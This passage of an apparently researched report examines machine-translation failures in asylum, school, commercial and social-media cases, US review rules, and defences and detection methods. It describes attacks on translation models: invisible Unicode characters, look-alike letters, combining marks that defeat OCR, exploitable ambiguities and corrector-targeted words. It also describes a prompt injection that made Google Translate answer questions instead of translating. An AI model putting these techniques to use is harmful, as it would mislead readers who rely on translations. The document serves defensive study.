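Asylum cases provide clearer evidence of harm. An American court rejected the claim of a Pashto-speaking Afghan woman because she had said in interviews that she went through an event alone, while her written statement seemed to mention other people. A crisis translator who compared the documents in 2020 found that translation software had changed "I" to "we", according to Rest of World's *AI translation is jeopardizing Afghan asylum claims* (2023). Both versions were grammatical and plausible, so the error could not be detected from the English statement alone. It was discovered only because the statement contradicted her interviews, which the court took as a sign that she was unreliable.

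Respond Crisis Translation, the translator's organisation, lists another case in *The Guardian on Respond’s language rights interventions*. A survivor of domestic violence had described abuse by "mi jefe", which literally means "my boss" but is also a common colloquial term for one's father. Because of this ordinary lexical ambiguity, a literal translation would misreport violence within a family as violence at work.

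The one figure that circulates about such errors, 40%, also comes from Respond Crisis Translation. TRT World's *AI's 'insane' translation mistakes endanger US asylum cases* reports that a translator in the group estimated that machine translation had caused problems in 40% of the Afghan asylum cases he had worked on. Rest of World quotes a member of the group's Afghan team, possibly the same person, who expected that at least 40% of asylum decisions would be wrong if people relied on machine translation. The first figure is an estimate about past cases and the second is a prediction, so neither is a count of actual errors. The group's cases are also not a representative sample, since applicants tend to look for a crisis translator after something has gone wrong.

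### Schools

In education, the person who acts on a wrong translation is often a parent. Suppose a school form asks parents to "list any allergies to food and medicines your child takes". The school wants to know the child's food allergies and what medicines the child takes, but the sentence can also be read as asking only about allergies, to food and to medicines. A Spanish translation that repeats the preposition ("alergias a alimentos y a medicamentos") has only the second meaning. A parent who answers the translated question correctly will leave out the child's inhaler, and the school will assume the child doesn't use one.

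Errors of this kind are probably more common in some languages than in others. The DC Office of Human Rights' *Best Practices for Usage of MT Software Guide* (2025) warns the city's public bodies that machine translation from English is often materially less accurate into non-European languages and languages that don't use the Roman alphabet.

School interpreters fear that federal policy will encourage schools to use more translation software with less checking. In *Language Access in Education* (2025), the American Association for Interpreters and Translators in Education objects to Justice Department guidance that, in its view, promotes AI translation without oversight of quality. The association's members have a stake in the matter, but their concerns may still be valid. In *Federal Push for English-Only Services Worries Educators, Advocates* (Najarro, 2025), specialists in teaching English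 learners saw no immediate effect on schools but worried about the longer term.

### Businesses and online platforms

A company that hires a translation firm may be using machine translation without knowing it, because a customer can't tell from a tidy document how much of it a person has read. Rest of World reports that some of the largest translation firms have built machine translation into their work for film companies and law firms. Three firms that advertise it, LanguageLine, TransPerfect and Lionbridge, also hold contracts with US immigration agencies, some worth millions of dollars.

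Parties to commercial documents may also have a motive to exploit ambiguity, because they can have opposed interests and read the same clause in different languages. For example, a supplier might promise to replace "damaged boxes and labels". In one possible French translation, "les boîtes endommagées et les étiquettes", the supplier promises new labels whether or not the old ones are damaged. A buyer who noticed this could insist on new labels, and a supplier who had planned the ambiguity could later point to the English and refuse. Parties to large contracts usually name one language version as binding and pay lawyers to read it, so the risk is greater in emails, order forms and terms of sale.

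Social media companies often publish the output of their own machine translation systems without a person seeing it first. In October 2023, Instagram's automatic translation inserted the word "terrorist" into the profiles of some users who had written "Palestinian" in English next to a Palestinian flag and the Arabic phrase "alhamdulillah" (praise be to God). Instagram's owner, Meta, apologised and called it a bug (Taylor, 2023, *Instagram apologises for adding ‘terrorist’ to some Palestinian user profiles*).

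LLM translators make such mistakes too. In 2026, India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, praised an airline captain named Smit Machchhar, and Grok, xAI's chatbot, translated the post as "Captain Mosquito Smith is a hero". The surname is also the Hindi word for mosquito. The Free Press Journal's *Flydubai Flight FZ1073 Stabbing* reports that Grok produced a correct translation and explained the mix-up after a user complained. Grok was therefore able to translate the name correctly but failed on its first attempt. The error was absurd enough for readers to notice and mock.

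One case was deliberate and public. In early 2026, users found that a new mode of Google Translate would sometimes answer questions in the text instead of translating them, as Android Authority's *People are getting Google Translate to chat instead of translate* (2026) describes. This is the prompt injection that Miceli-Barone and Sun had tested two years earlier, now in a publicly available product. It worked only in certain languages, and switching to the older mode prevented it. The users were curious and posted the results themselves, and there are no reports that they deceived anyone.

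### Accident or manipulation

| Case | What misled the software | Consequence | Intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook greeting, 2017 | Correctly spelt dialect word | Arrest | Accident |
| Kansas traffic stop, 2017 | Verb with two meanings | Court excluded the evidence | Accident |
| Afghan asylum claim | Unknown ("I" became "we") | Court rejected the claim | Accident |
| "Mi jefe" | Noun with two meanings | Asylum claim at risk | Accident |
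| Instagram profiles, 2023 | Unknown (Meta called it a bug) | Public apology | Accident |
| "Captain Mosquito Smith", 2026 | Surname that is also a noun | Ridicule | Accident |
| Google Translate chats, 2026 | Question in the source text | None reported | Deliberate |

"Accident" here means that nobody has produced evidence of intent. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI failures, also classes the 2017 arrest as unintentional, but it bases that label on how the reports present the case rather than on an investigation.

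None of the seven cases is known to involve a misspelling or a sentence that can be parsed in two ways. Where the cause is reasonably clear, it is usually a single word that is rare or has a second meaning. This fits the laboratory evidence, in which lexical ambiguity was the easiest kind to exploit. The pattern may also reflect which errors journalists can explain briefly.

None of the six harmful or embarrassing cases is a confirmed manipulation, but a successful manipulation would be less likely to come to light. In most of these cases, the mistranslation hurt someone who knew what the original meant. The construction worker could tell the police what he had written, Cruz-Zamora had a lawyer and two interpreters examined the conversation, and the Afghan woman had a translator on her side. When a writer successfully manipulates a translation, the person who knows the original meaning benefits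 from the error, while the victim can't read the original and has no reason to complain.

A manipulator who operates the translator would be no easier to catch. Nothing suggests that the Kansas trooper wanted a misleading question, but if an officer did, the record would look the same. The tape would include the driver's "yes" but not the text the driver had read.

An investigator who finds a wrong translation has good statistical reasons to call it an accident. Suppose a service seriously mistranslates 10,000 of ten million texts by chance, and manipulators submit 100 texts, 20 of which are mistranslated as intended. Only 20 of the 10,020 wrong translations, or 0.2%, are then deliberate. But if one in a hundred of the chance errors benefits the text's author, the 20 deliberate errors make up a sixth of the 120 errors that benefit an author. These numbers are invented, but the effect is general.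 An investigator should therefore ask who gained from the mistake before studying the wording.

Collected cases cannot show how often translations go wrong in official use, because nobody knows how many translations the cases came from or how many errors went unnoticed. USCIS carried out 11,740 social media screenings in the 2018 fiscal year, according to ProPublica, but there is no matching count of mistranslated posts. The agency could estimate the error rate with fairly little work. If 2% of translations contain a serious error, bilingual reviewers could estimate the rate to within one percentage point by checking about 750 translations chosen at random. They would probably still miss errors that someone caused deliberately, which are likely to be far rarer.

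### US rules on human review

The most specific rule applies to health care. If a hospital or insurer uses machine translation, a qualified human translator must review the result when the text is critical to a person's rights or benefits, when accuracy is essential, or when the source text contains complex, technical or non-literal language. The US health department finalised this rule in April 2024, and it was still in the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations, in July 2026. The National Health Law Program, a legal advocacy group, explains in a December 2025 update that the rule binds recipients of federal health funds, federal health programmes and the insurance marketplaces.

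Slator's *US Health Agency Set to Mandate Machine Translation Post-Editing for ‘Critical Text’* reports that when the department proposed the rule in 2022, it cited a review of the research in which every study had found unacceptably high error rates. Given its age, that review is weak evidence about LLM translators. The timing of the human check is also looser than the rule suggests. The department explained the requirements in a letter of December 2024 (HHS Office for Civil Rights' *Language Access Provisions of the Final Rule Implementing Section 1557* (2024)). McDermott Will & Emery's *HHS Letter Reiterates Expectations for Language Accessibility* summarizes the letter as requiring the check "as soon as practicable". On that reading, a patient might see the unchecked translation first.

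President Trump declared English the official language of the United States in March 2025. On 14 July, Attorney General Pam Bondi sent federal agencies a memo, the US Department of Justice's *Implementation of Executive Order No. 14,224* (2025), encouraging them to offer fewer services in other languages and to consider "responsible use" of AI and machine translation for the rest. Nextgov's *Justice pushes agencies to use AI-assisted translations, when offering them at all* (2025) noted that the memo doesn't mention human review, although under the government's own guide on translation technology, agencies should have a competent human translator check every translation.

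Bondi also suspended the department's older guidance and its website on the subject, and promised a replacement within 180 days, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Environmental Justice Tracker*. That period ended on 10 January 2026, and it isn't clear whether the department met the deadline. The memo applies only to federal agencies. According to the National Health Law Program's *Language Access is Mission Critical… and Still the Law*, state health departments and other recipients of federal money have the same duties as before. Thirteen states, the District of Columbia and more than 60 localities also had their own language-access policies by November 2025, according to the Migration Policy Institute.

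Federal agencies must also test "high-impact" AI before they use it. The definition, as quoted in the National Law Review, covers systems whose output is "a principal basis" for decisions with a significant effect on rights or safety. An agency could argue that a machine translation system is not high-impact, because the officer makes the decision and the translation only informs it. USCIS has taken a similar position about refugees' social media, saying that what it finds there will not by itself be a reason to turn a refugee away.

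These policies, even where they require a person to check translations, mostly concern what institutions write to the public. A manipulator would more often write something that an official then reads in translation. The health rule is worded broadly enough to include a patient's letter to a hospital, but Bondi's memo is about communicating with people who have limited English and contains no instructions for an officer reading their posts.

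## Defences that clean the text or harden the model

An official who reads foreign posts through a commercial translator can't change the model, but can clean the text before submitting it. The company that runs the service can clean the text for every customer, and can also train or design the model to cope with altered text.

### Removing hidden characters

*Character normalisation* undoes changes that a reader can't see. It replaces unusual character codes with the ones that normally produce the same visible text. Boucher and colleagues propose a rule for each of the four attacks they tested:

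- delete invisible characters
- replace look-alike letters with their common counterparts
- store text in the order in which the screen displays it
- carry out each backspace, so that the letters it hides disappear

Under the third rule, the translator receives the same account number that the reader sees. The backspace rule is also fairly safe, since ordinary text rarely contains backspaces. The first two rules can damage legitimate text.

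A filter for invisible characters needs a complete list of them. Boucher and colleagues used three in their attacks, but *Fall of Giants* identifies 24 that are open to misuse. Some languages need a few of these characters. The Persian word for "I want", می‌خواهم, contains one that keeps two letters from joining. If a filter deletes it, a Persian reader will still recognise the word, but the translation system gets a less standard spelling, which is the kind of problem the filter was meant to prevent. A filter can avoid this by deleting invisible characters only between Latin letters. For applications that have to keep the characters, Boucher and colleagues suggest adding them to the model's vocabulary.

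Look-alike letters are harder to handle. The Unicode Consortium, which maintains the standard list of character codes, publishes tables of characters that people confuse. But replacing every Cyrillic а with a Latin a would ruin Russian text, so a filter has to consider the surrounding letters. A filter that only looks for mixed alphabets within a word will easily find one Cyrillic letter in "PayPal". It will miss the Russian word "сор" (litter) if someone puts it in an English sentence in place of "cop", which looks exactly the same, because every letter in "сор" is Cyrillic.

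### Reading the text from an image

Boucher and colleagues didn't measure how well these rules work, but they tested a more general defence that draws the text as an image, reads it back with optical character recognition (OCR), and translates the result. Texts that look the same should then give the translator the same input.

They applied this to the 500 altered sentences they had made for each type of attack on Facebook's English–French model. It stopped every attack that used invisible characters, reversed order or backspaces, and most of those that used look-alike letters. But OCR sometimes misreads clean text too, which lowered the model's BLEU score on unaltered sentences by 6.2%. The test also favoured the defence, because the researchers had tuned the OCR software to the font they drew the text in.

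Boucher, Blessing and colleagues then got past the OCR defence in *When Vision Fails* (2023) by adding Unicode *combining marks*, which put an accent on the preceding letter. Their program used only the model's output to search for the most damaging marks to add to a sentence, up to a limit of five. The English–French model's chrF score fell from 60.9 to 24.2, even though OCR processed the text first.

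These marks are visible, so they lack the main advantage of the earlier attacks. But they don't stop people from reading the text. In a survey with 194 usable responses, between 93% and 98% of respondents could retype a sentence correctly without its marks. The sentences were very short, such as "I'll work on it if I can."

The proposed remedy is to delete combining marks before drawing the text. This filter would restore the original text in these experiments, but it covers only the 112 marks in the main block, out of the 256 that Unicode defines. It can also remove accents that matter. A computer can store "ê" as one character or as an "e" followed by a combining mark. If a French text uses the second form, the filter turns both "pêcheur" (fisherman) and "pécheur" (sinner) into "pecheur".

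A more careful filter would first merge letters and their marks into single characters where Unicode has them, then delete any marks left over. This protects French, but it also lets through an attacker's accents if they merge too. It would still damage Yoruba, which has letters with both a dot below and a tone mark that Unicode can't store as one character.

### Correcting the spelling

Normalisation doesn't help with ordinary misspellings, which consist of normal characters. Belinkov and Bisk ran Google's spelling checker on texts to which they had added natural errors, accepted its first suggestion for every mistake it flagged, and gave the corrected text to Google Translate.

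| Source language | BLEU, clean text | BLEU, natural errors | BLEU, after spelling correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 43.3 | 16.7 | 21.4 |
| German | 38.7 | 18.6 | 25.0 |
| Czech | 26.5 | 12.3 | 11.2 |

Correction recovered 18% of the loss in French and 32% in German, but made the Czech translations slightly worse. For Czech, the checker often listed many possible word forms, so its first suggestion was probably often wrong. Many of the French errors were wrong homophones or verb forms. These are real words, like "poison" for "poisson", so a checker that only flags unknown words can't find them.

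Peters and Martins tested two newer correctors on English. JamSpell is a small program that looks at sequences of three words and can process more than 10,000 tokens per second on a laptop. The other is a version of mT5, a 1.2-billion-parameter language model, which they trained to correct spelling. It uses more context but is much slower, and it sometimes invents text.

mT5 was the better corrector. When every word had two letters swapped, the text's chrF similarity to the clean original was 40.0. JamSpell raised this to 75.5 and mT5 to 85.8. The difference was largest for dropped letters, where JamSpell reached only 63.5 and mT5 83.2.

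How much spelling correction helped depended on the translation system. For English to French, correction with mT5 raised the score of OPUS, the most fragile system, by more than 40 COMET points when at least half the words had typos. NLLB and Tower gained less, and GPT-3.5 did slightly worse with correction than without. On clean text, mT5 never lowered scores by more than 0.11 points, and JamSpell never lowered them by more than half a point.

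Correction made translations of Reddit posts worse, although the results above suggest it has almost no downside. The table gives COMET scores for English to French. For "Best of three", the researchers used the reference translations to pick the best of the three versions of each sentence, which a real user couldn't do.

| System | No correction | JamSpell | mT5 | Best of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
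| OPUS | 77.5 | 76.4 | 76.4 | 78.7 |
| NLLB | 79.2 | 78.1 | 77.9 | 80.1 |
| Tower | 80.7 | 79.2 | 79.3 | 81.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 81.3 | 79.7 | 80.2 | 82.2 |

Both correctors, mT5 and JamSpell, lowered every system's score by more than a point. With Tower, mT5 improved the translation of 29% of the posts and worsened 35%, while JamSpell improved 9% and worsened 24%. Further training on Reddit posts and their translations worked better, raising OPUS to 79.4 and NLLB to 80.9, both above their best-of-three scores.

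A likely reason is that there was little to correct. Let $e$ be the share of words that are misspelt, $r$ the share of those that the corrector repairs, and $f$ the share of correct words that it wrongly changes. It repairs more words than it damages only if

$$r e > f(1 - e)$$

About 2.2% of the English words in the Reddit set are misspelt. A corrector that repairs 80% of these does more harm than good if it also changes more than 1.8% of the correct words. When half the words are misspelt, that limit rises to 80%. Both correctors were trained on other kinds of text, so they may have mistaken slang and usernames for misspellings.

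The formula gives equal weight to repairs and wrong changes. With a strong translation model, a repair is worth less, because the model would often have translated the typo correctly anyway. A wrong change still does as much harm, since it replaces the word with a different, correctly spelt one and leaves the model no sign of the original.

### When a corrector changes a name

A traditional corrector chooses the word $w$ that best explains the typed word $t$:

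$$\hat{w} = \arg\max_w P(w)\,P(t \mid w)$$

$P(w)$ is the probability of the word in its context, and $P(t \mid w)$ is the probability that someone who meant $w$ would type $t$.

Suppose a letter says "Marin owes me the money", "Martin" is 2,000 times as common as "Marin" in such a sentence, and one typist in 1,000 would drop the t. "Martin" then scores about twice as high as "Marin", so the corrector changes the name. Even if all its probabilities are accurate, it will be wrong in about one in three such cases. When it is wrong, even an accurate translation of the corrected text will name the wrong debtor, and nobody who reads only the translation can tell.

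The same thing can happen to a rare word. A corrector that relies on context might turn "poison grillé" back into "poisson grillé", but it might also turn a real warning about poison into one about fish. The Palestinian construction worker's greeting was correctly spelt colloquial Arabic, but a corrector trained on formal Arabic might have replaced it with a more familiar word before translation.

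A manipulator can also exploit a spelling corrector by writing a rare but correct word that it is likely to change. A safer program would mark doubtful words and let someone who knows the source language decide. It could also leave capitalised words and known names alone, but then it would miss typos in names. No corrector can reliably repair a mistyped amount, because any string of digits is a possible number.

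### Training on damaged text

Developers can also train the model to handle errors instead of cleaning the text. They add errors to the source sentences in its training data and leave the translations unchanged, so the model learns to translate correctly despite the errors. This is called *adversarial training* when developers choose the errors to mislead the model, though researchers often use the term for random errors too.

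Belinkov and Bisk did this with charCNN, the model that builds word vectors from letters. These are its BLEU scores for French to English:

| Errors in training | Clean text | All letters scrambled | Wrong keys | Natural errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.5 | 1.7 | 8.3 | 17.4 |
| Scrambled letters | 39.5 | 39.7 | 3.1 | 16.6 |
| Wrong keys | 38.5 | 1.1 | 38.9 | 16.9 |
| Natural errors | 28.8 | 1.0 | 6.6 | 36.0 |
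| All three | 37.0 | 36.6 | 35.3 | 31.8 |

The model improved mainly on the kinds of error it had trained on. Training on wrong keys more than quadrupled its score on wrong keys but slightly lowered its score on natural errors. Training on a mixture of all three kinds of error gave the best average score but lowered the score on clean text by 5.5 points.

One reason for the poor transfer is that people's mistakes differ from the program's. In a sample of about 40 natural German errors, 34% came from how words sound, such as "Trozdem" for "Trotzdem", and 32% were missing letters. The program produced neither kind of error.

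The gain on natural errors probably overstates what the model learned. The misspellings in the training and test texts came from the same list, and the misspelled test text had about the same share of words the model had never seen as clean text did, so the model could have memorised many of the misspellings.

Ebrahimi and colleagues trained the same kind of model on errors chosen with the gradient. For each batch of sentences, the program picked the most damaging edit for every word, and the model then trained on both the clean and the damaged version. This took three times as long as ordinary training. They also trained a model on random letter edits, and another on a combination of gradient-chosen, natural and scrambled errors. The BLEU scores are again for French to English:

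| Errors in training | Clean text | Natural errors | Wrong keys | Random edits | Gradient-chosen edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.5 | 19.2 | 12.1 | 6.9 | 5.4 |
| Random edits | 34.5 | 21.6 | 28.5 | 32.6 | 13.6 |
| Gradient-chosen edits | 37.2 | 23.7 | 31.2 | 32.7 | 31.9 |
| Combination | 37.8 | 30.3 | 29.4 | 32.0 | 30.0 |

The model trained on random edits shows the gap between average and worst-case robustness. It handled random edits well, but its score fell by more than half when an attacker chose the edits. The comparison exaggerates the gap, because the researchers attacked this model using text that already contained random edits, whereas the attacks on the models in the other three rows started from clean text.

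Training on chosen edits also protected the model against random ones, and it helped somewhat with natural errors the model hadn't trained on. Scores on clean text fell by only 0.4 points in French and 0.9 in Czech, and didn't fall in German, probably partly because the training included clean sentences.

However, the test used the same kind of attack as the training, with one edit in every word. Ebrahimi and colleagues didn't report whether the trained models resisted their attacks that remove or replace a particular word. Those attacks use fewer edits and would be more useful to a manipulator, so a higher BLEU score on this test is weak evidence of protection against them.

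### Models that read letters, bytes or images

A model's design can also reduce the effect of a typo. A byte-level model reads text as bytes, the numbers a computer uses to store it, usually one for an English letter and two for a Cyrillic one. "Night" is five bytes. Typing "nighr" changes one of them, and replacing the i with its Cyrillic look-alike changes one byte into two. The other four bytes stay the same in both cases, whereas a subword tokenizer may replace the whole word with unfamiliar fragments.

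Models that read individual letters or bytes have to process a longer input. A 20-word sentence with five letters per word has 119 bytes, including spaces, but only about 25 subword tokens at OPUS's rate for English. Attention compares every position with every other, so the byte version needs about 23 times as many comparisons. Peters and Martins describe the evidence as mixed on whether such models are more robust, and the letter-based models of 2017 did badly on typos when trained only on clean text.

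Belinkov and Bisk also tried representing each word by the average of its letters' vectors, so that scrambling the letters changes nothing. In French, this model scored 34.3 BLEU on both clean and scrambled text. But that was 8.3 points below charCNN on clean text, and the model did badly with wrong keys (4.3) and barely worked in Czech. It also represents German "Lied" (song) and "Leid" (suffering) identically, because they have the same letters. An attacker who swapped two letters to turn one into the other would change the word a reader sees without changing the model's input.

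A visual text model takes an image of the text as its input, without converting it back to characters. Invisible characters therefore have no effect, and characters that look identical produce the same input. The model still fails on added accent marks. In *When Vision Fails*, adding up to five marks per sentence lowered a German–English visual model's chrF score from 57.9 to 24.5. Added marks also lowered the score of CANINE, a model that processes individual characters, from 67.6 to 5.0 on a question-answering task.

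Visual models also bring practical problems. The developer has to set the font, letter size and image size, and split long text into several images. If a word crosses the edge of an image, the model may misread it.

### What LLM translators still need

Character normalisation is worth keeping for an LLM translator. It adds almost no overhead, works with any model, and removes changes that honest writers rarely have reason to make. The filter only needs to exempt languages that use the characters it normalises.

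The case for automatic spelling correction is much weaker. Typos at the rate found on Reddit would lower GPT-3.5's score by only about 0.1 COMET points, so even a perfect corrector could improve it very little. Both real correctors lowered it by more than a point. Correction makes sense for a small, fragile translation model that receives heavily damaged text, such as the output of poor OCR.

Peters and Martins note that special training becomes more expensive as models grow, and that developers can't add a special architecture to an existing model. LLM translators still handle misspelt text poorly, but tests that only measure the damage don't show which defence would reduce it. Zhu and colleagues made repairs inside Llama 3.1 using the clean version of the text, which a translation service doesn't have.

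Adversarial training may therefore still be useful for LLMs, particularly against chosen edits, but a company can't use the gains measured on small models from 2018 to judge whether the training is worth the cost.

### Rewriting an ambiguous sentence

None of these defences helps with an ambiguous sentence that is spelt correctly. Filters and correctors have nothing to fix in "I saw the child with a telescope", and training on typos doesn't help because the model already receives the words the author wrote. Adding ambiguous sentences to the training data would train the model towards one reading, which may be wrong in the next sentence.

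One remedy is to rewrite the sentence before translating it. "Through a telescope, I saw the child" and "I saw the child who had a telescope" each have one sensible reading. The author can check the rewritten sentence in their own language, even if they can't read the translation.

Small changes are often enough:

| Ambiguous source text | Clearer version |
|---|---|
| List any allergies to food and medicines your child takes. | List the medicines your child takes. Then list any food allergies. |
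| We will replace damaged boxes and labels. | We will replace all labels and any damaged boxes. |
| Can I search the car? | May I look inside the car for drugs? |

These are only some of the possible meanings. If the school also wants to know about allergies to medicines, it needs to ask about them separately. An LLM could suggest the rewrites, but if it also chooses between them, it is still guessing the meaning, just at an earlier step.

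The other remedy is to ask the author, "Who had the telescope?" The software should ask only when the answer affects the translation. For this sentence, the answer normally matters when translating into Chinese but usually not into German.

Software can only ask the author about an ambiguity if it detects one, and the LLMs that Mo and colleagues tested were bad at this. False alarms are also a problem. Suppose 5 of 100 sentences are ambiguous in a way that matters, and a program flags 80% of these but also 20% of the rest. The author would get 23 questions, only 4 of them useful, and might soon stop reading them carefully.

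Both remedies suit a school, hospital or police officer who wants to be understood. They are less useful to someone translating a social media post or an old letter, because its author may be impossible to reach. An author who chose ambiguous wording on purpose can also lie about what it means, but after confirming a reading they can no longer blame the software for misunderstanding them.

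## Methods for detecting a manipulated translation

*Structure-Invariant Testing for Machine Translation* (He, Meister and Su, 2019) describes a father who used Google Translate to read Zurich Zoo's ticket rules. According to the English translation, children up to 15 got in free with a valid ID. The zoo refused his 14-year-old son free entry because the German offers it only on the child's birthday, a condition the translation omitted. The English was fluent and plausible, so the father had no reason to doubt it.

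To find an error like this, a reader or a program has to compare the translation with something else, such as the source text, another system's translation, or translations of slightly different sentences.

### Changing one word and translating again

*Consistency testing* assumes that two sentences that differ by one word should usually have translations with the same structure. He and colleagues' program, Structure-Invariant Testing (SIT), works in four steps:

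1. It hides a noun or adjective in the source text and has BERT, a language model that fills gaps in text, suggest replacements of the same part of speech. It repeats this for the other nouns and adjectives.
2. It sends the original sentence and all the variants to the translator.
3. A parser labels the grammatical relations in each translation, such as which word is the subject of which verb.
4. The program compares the relations in the original's translation with those in each variant's.

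If $n_r$ is the number of relations of type $r$ in the translation of the original and $n'_r$ the number in the translation of a variant, the distance between them is

$$d = \sum_r |n_r - n'_r|$$

Suppose one translation has one object and three adjectives attached to nouns, and the other has two objects and one such adjective. The distance is then 1 + 2 = 3. The program issues a warning when the distance exceeds a user-set threshold.

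In one example, Google correctly translated "I live on campus with smart people" into Chinese, and did so again when "smart" was replaced with "cute". With "tall", the Chinese meant that the speaker lives on campus and is tall. The change in the translation's structure exposed the error.

He and colleagues tested SIT on 200 sentences from CNN articles, translated from English into Chinese. It issued warnings for 92 of Google's translations, and 64 of those warnings (69.5%) were justified. For Bing, 70 of 100 warnings were justified. Comparing the translations character by character, without a parser, lowered the share of justified warnings to 55% for Google and 59% for Bing. A much higher threshold produced fewer warnings about Bing's translations, but 86% of them were justified.

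The false alarms had several causes. BERT sometimes produced a strange variant, such as changing "on the way" to "on the fact", and the parser made mistakes. Some sentences also have two good translations with different structures.

A warning counted as justified if the translation of either the original or the variant was wrong. This suits a developer looking for bugs, but a reader cares only about the original. For example, Google correctly translated a sentence about "bastions of privilege" and mistranslated it only when SIT changed "bastions" to "prisoners". That warning would lead a reader to doubt a correct translation.

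### Removing words instead of replacing them

*Machine Translation Testing via Syntactic Tree Pruning* describes a program that shortens the sentence. It keeps the core, such as the subject, verb and object, and removes the other words and phrases step by step. A shorter source text shouldn't add anything to the translation, so the program counts the new words:

$$d = |B(T(x')) \setminus B(T(x))|$$

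$T(x)$ is the translation of the full sentence, $T(x')$ is the translation of the shortened one, and $B$ lists the words in a translation regardless of order. The result is the number of words that appear only in the translation of the shortened sentence.

This method catches Google's mistake in the film review that mentions "a similarly affecting scene". If the program removes "similarly", Google translates "affecting" correctly as "moving". That word is missing from the first translation, so the program issues a warning. SIT issues no warning, because replacing "scene" with "moment" leaves the mistake in place and both translations therefore have the same structure.

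The researchers tested the program on 1,200 English news sentences, again with Chinese as the target language:

| Result | Google | Bing |
|---|---|---|
| Justified warnings, at least one new word | 64.5% | 65.4% |
| Justified warnings, more than six new words | 80.9% | 84.3% |
| Wrong translations found, including those of shortened sentences | 5,073 | 5,100 |
| Share of wrong original translations found by pruning | 73% | 75% |
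| Share of wrong original translations found by SIT | 12% | 11% |

The last two rows matter most to a reader. Pruning found about three-quarters of the wrong translations of sentences that a person had written, while SIT found about one in eight or nine.

The share of justified warnings is less impressive than it looks, because most of the translations seem to have contained errors. Pruning found 604 of Google's wrong translations of the original sentences. If that is 73% of all the wrong ones, the annotators must have found an error in about 69% of them overall. The same calculation gives 77% for Bing. A program that picked sentences at random would therefore have been right at least as often as pruning at its most sensitive setting. Only the stricter setting clearly does better than chance.

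Both studies used ordinary news sentences, so they don't show how well consistency testing detects manipulation. It would probably miss the menu with "poison grillé". If the program replaces "grillé" with the word for "fried", the translation becomes "fried poison", which has the same structure as "grilled poison". An optimised word change may be easier to catch because it depends on a particular combination of tokens, and removing one of them could restore the normal translation.

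A warning about an ambiguous sentence can be useful even if neither translation is wrong. Suppose a system translates "I saw the child with a telescope" into Chinese as if the speaker had used the telescope. If the program replaces "telescope" with "bag", the phrase has to describe the child instead of the seeing, and the structure of the translation changes. The warning shows that the system's parse depended on the noun, so a person can ask who had the telescope.

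### Translating the translation back

In a *back-translation check*, a program translates the output back into the source language and compares the result with the original. Anyone with access to a translator can do this, and it needs no reference translation. The table shows how it would work on four wrong translations. The Kansas back-translation comes from the court's ruling, and the others are what an accurate system should produce.

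| Source text | Wrong translation | Back-translation | Does the check reveal the error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can I search the car? | ¿Puedo buscar el auto? | Can I find the car? | Yes |
| German: free entry for children on their birthday | English: free entry for children | German: free entry for children | Yes |
| the hot spring of 1988 (the season) | German: heiße Quelle (a source of hot water) | hot spring | No |
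| poison grillé (a misspelling of "poisson") | grilled poison | poison grillé | No |

The check works well for omissions, because a translator normally can't restore words it never received. It also works when the wrong translation shares no meaning with the original word. "Buscar" came back as "find", so a trooper who had run the check before asking his question would have had a reason to rephrase it.

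Back-translation often misses errors caused by ambiguous words. English uses "spring" for both the season and the source of water, so even the wrong German word can be translated back as "spring". The same happens when a system translates a car's boot as footwear. In these cases, a perfect match between the source text and the back-translation is no evidence that the translation is right.

The menu passes the check because "grilled poison" is an accurate translation of the menu's text. To catch the error, the program would need information about what the restaurant meant.

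Back-translation may or may not reveal how a translation resolved a structural ambiguity. A Chinese translation in which the child has the telescope might be translated back as "I saw the child who had a telescope", and a careful reader would notice that this is more definite than the original. It might also be translated back as "I saw the child with a telescope", which hides the problem because the ambiguity has returned.

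According to Mo and colleagues, Mehrparvar and Pezzelle (2024) used back-translation to detect ambiguous sentences. They converted each sentence and its back-translations into vectors and measured the distance between them. An ambiguous sentence can have translations with different meanings, so its back-translations should differ more from the original. This should work if the translation has only one of the possible meanings and the back-translation makes that meaning explicit. It can't detect an ambiguity if the back-translation repeats the original's ambiguous wording, as with "hot spring", or if the translation is ambiguous in the same way.

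Poor translation can also produce a large difference between a sentence and its back-translation, even when nobody has tampered with the original. *We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity* (2023) used NLLB to translate English sentences into Yorùbá and back. "There will be more interesting seminars next quarter" came back as a sentence about exciting conventions "in the next half". Only one of nine crowdworkers accepted this as a possible meaning of the original. Eight of nine accepted the back-translation of another sentence, which had lost some detail.

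The researchers wanted some back-translations with the wrong meaning, so the examples don't show how often this happens. But the sentence about seminars illustrates the problem well. It is ambiguous because it can mean either a larger number of interesting seminars or seminars that are more interesting. A program that measures only distance can't distinguish that ambiguity from the change of "quarter" to "half".

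Deliberate attacks may not stand out much either. In the TransFool experiment, the altered sentences matched their back-translations only a little less closely than the originals did. A threshold that catches most altered sentences will also flag many originals, unless the scores vary little from sentence to sentence.

### Scoring a translation without a reference

Quality estimation compares the translation directly with the source text, so it can catch errors that round-trip translation misses. If a system translates "spring" into the German word for a water source in a sentence about a wedding, a good scorer should detect the mismatch.

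The score can miss manipulation because it measures how well the translation matches the source text as written. "Grilled poison" deserves a high score as a translation of "poison grillé". A translation of an ambiguous sentence may also deserve a high score, even if the writer intended the other reading.

A check for contradictions is more specific than a general quality score. *Can LLMs Detect Intrinsic Hallucinations in Paraphrasing and Machine Translation?* (2025) compares several LLMs with an entailment model, which predicts whether one text follows from another. On translations between English and French, the entailment model did at least as well as most of the LLMs. The LLMs' results also varied with the wording of the prompt, sometimes by a lot. A chatbot's answer to "Is this translation correct?" may therefore be unreliable.

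In principle, a strict entailment model could flag a translation that has resolved an ambiguity. "I saw the child with a telescope" doesn't entail that the child had the telescope, so a translation that says so goes beyond the source. But the model must first identify both readings, and the LLMs that Mo and colleagues tested on ambiguous sentences did this barely better than chance.

Kalikman and colleagues used a model called Sentinel to find texts that are hard to translate. Sentinel scores a source text without using its translation, though its developers trained it on human ratings of translations. Lower scores mean harder texts. "Good morning!" scores 0.46, and a sentence about an eccentric aristocrat scores 0.34.

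A translation service could use such scores to decide which texts need a human translator. But Sentinel gives a source text the same score whether the translation is right or wrong, so it can flag risky texts but can't detect translation errors. A model like this would rate a greeting as safe, yet Facebook's mistranslation of one led to an arrest.

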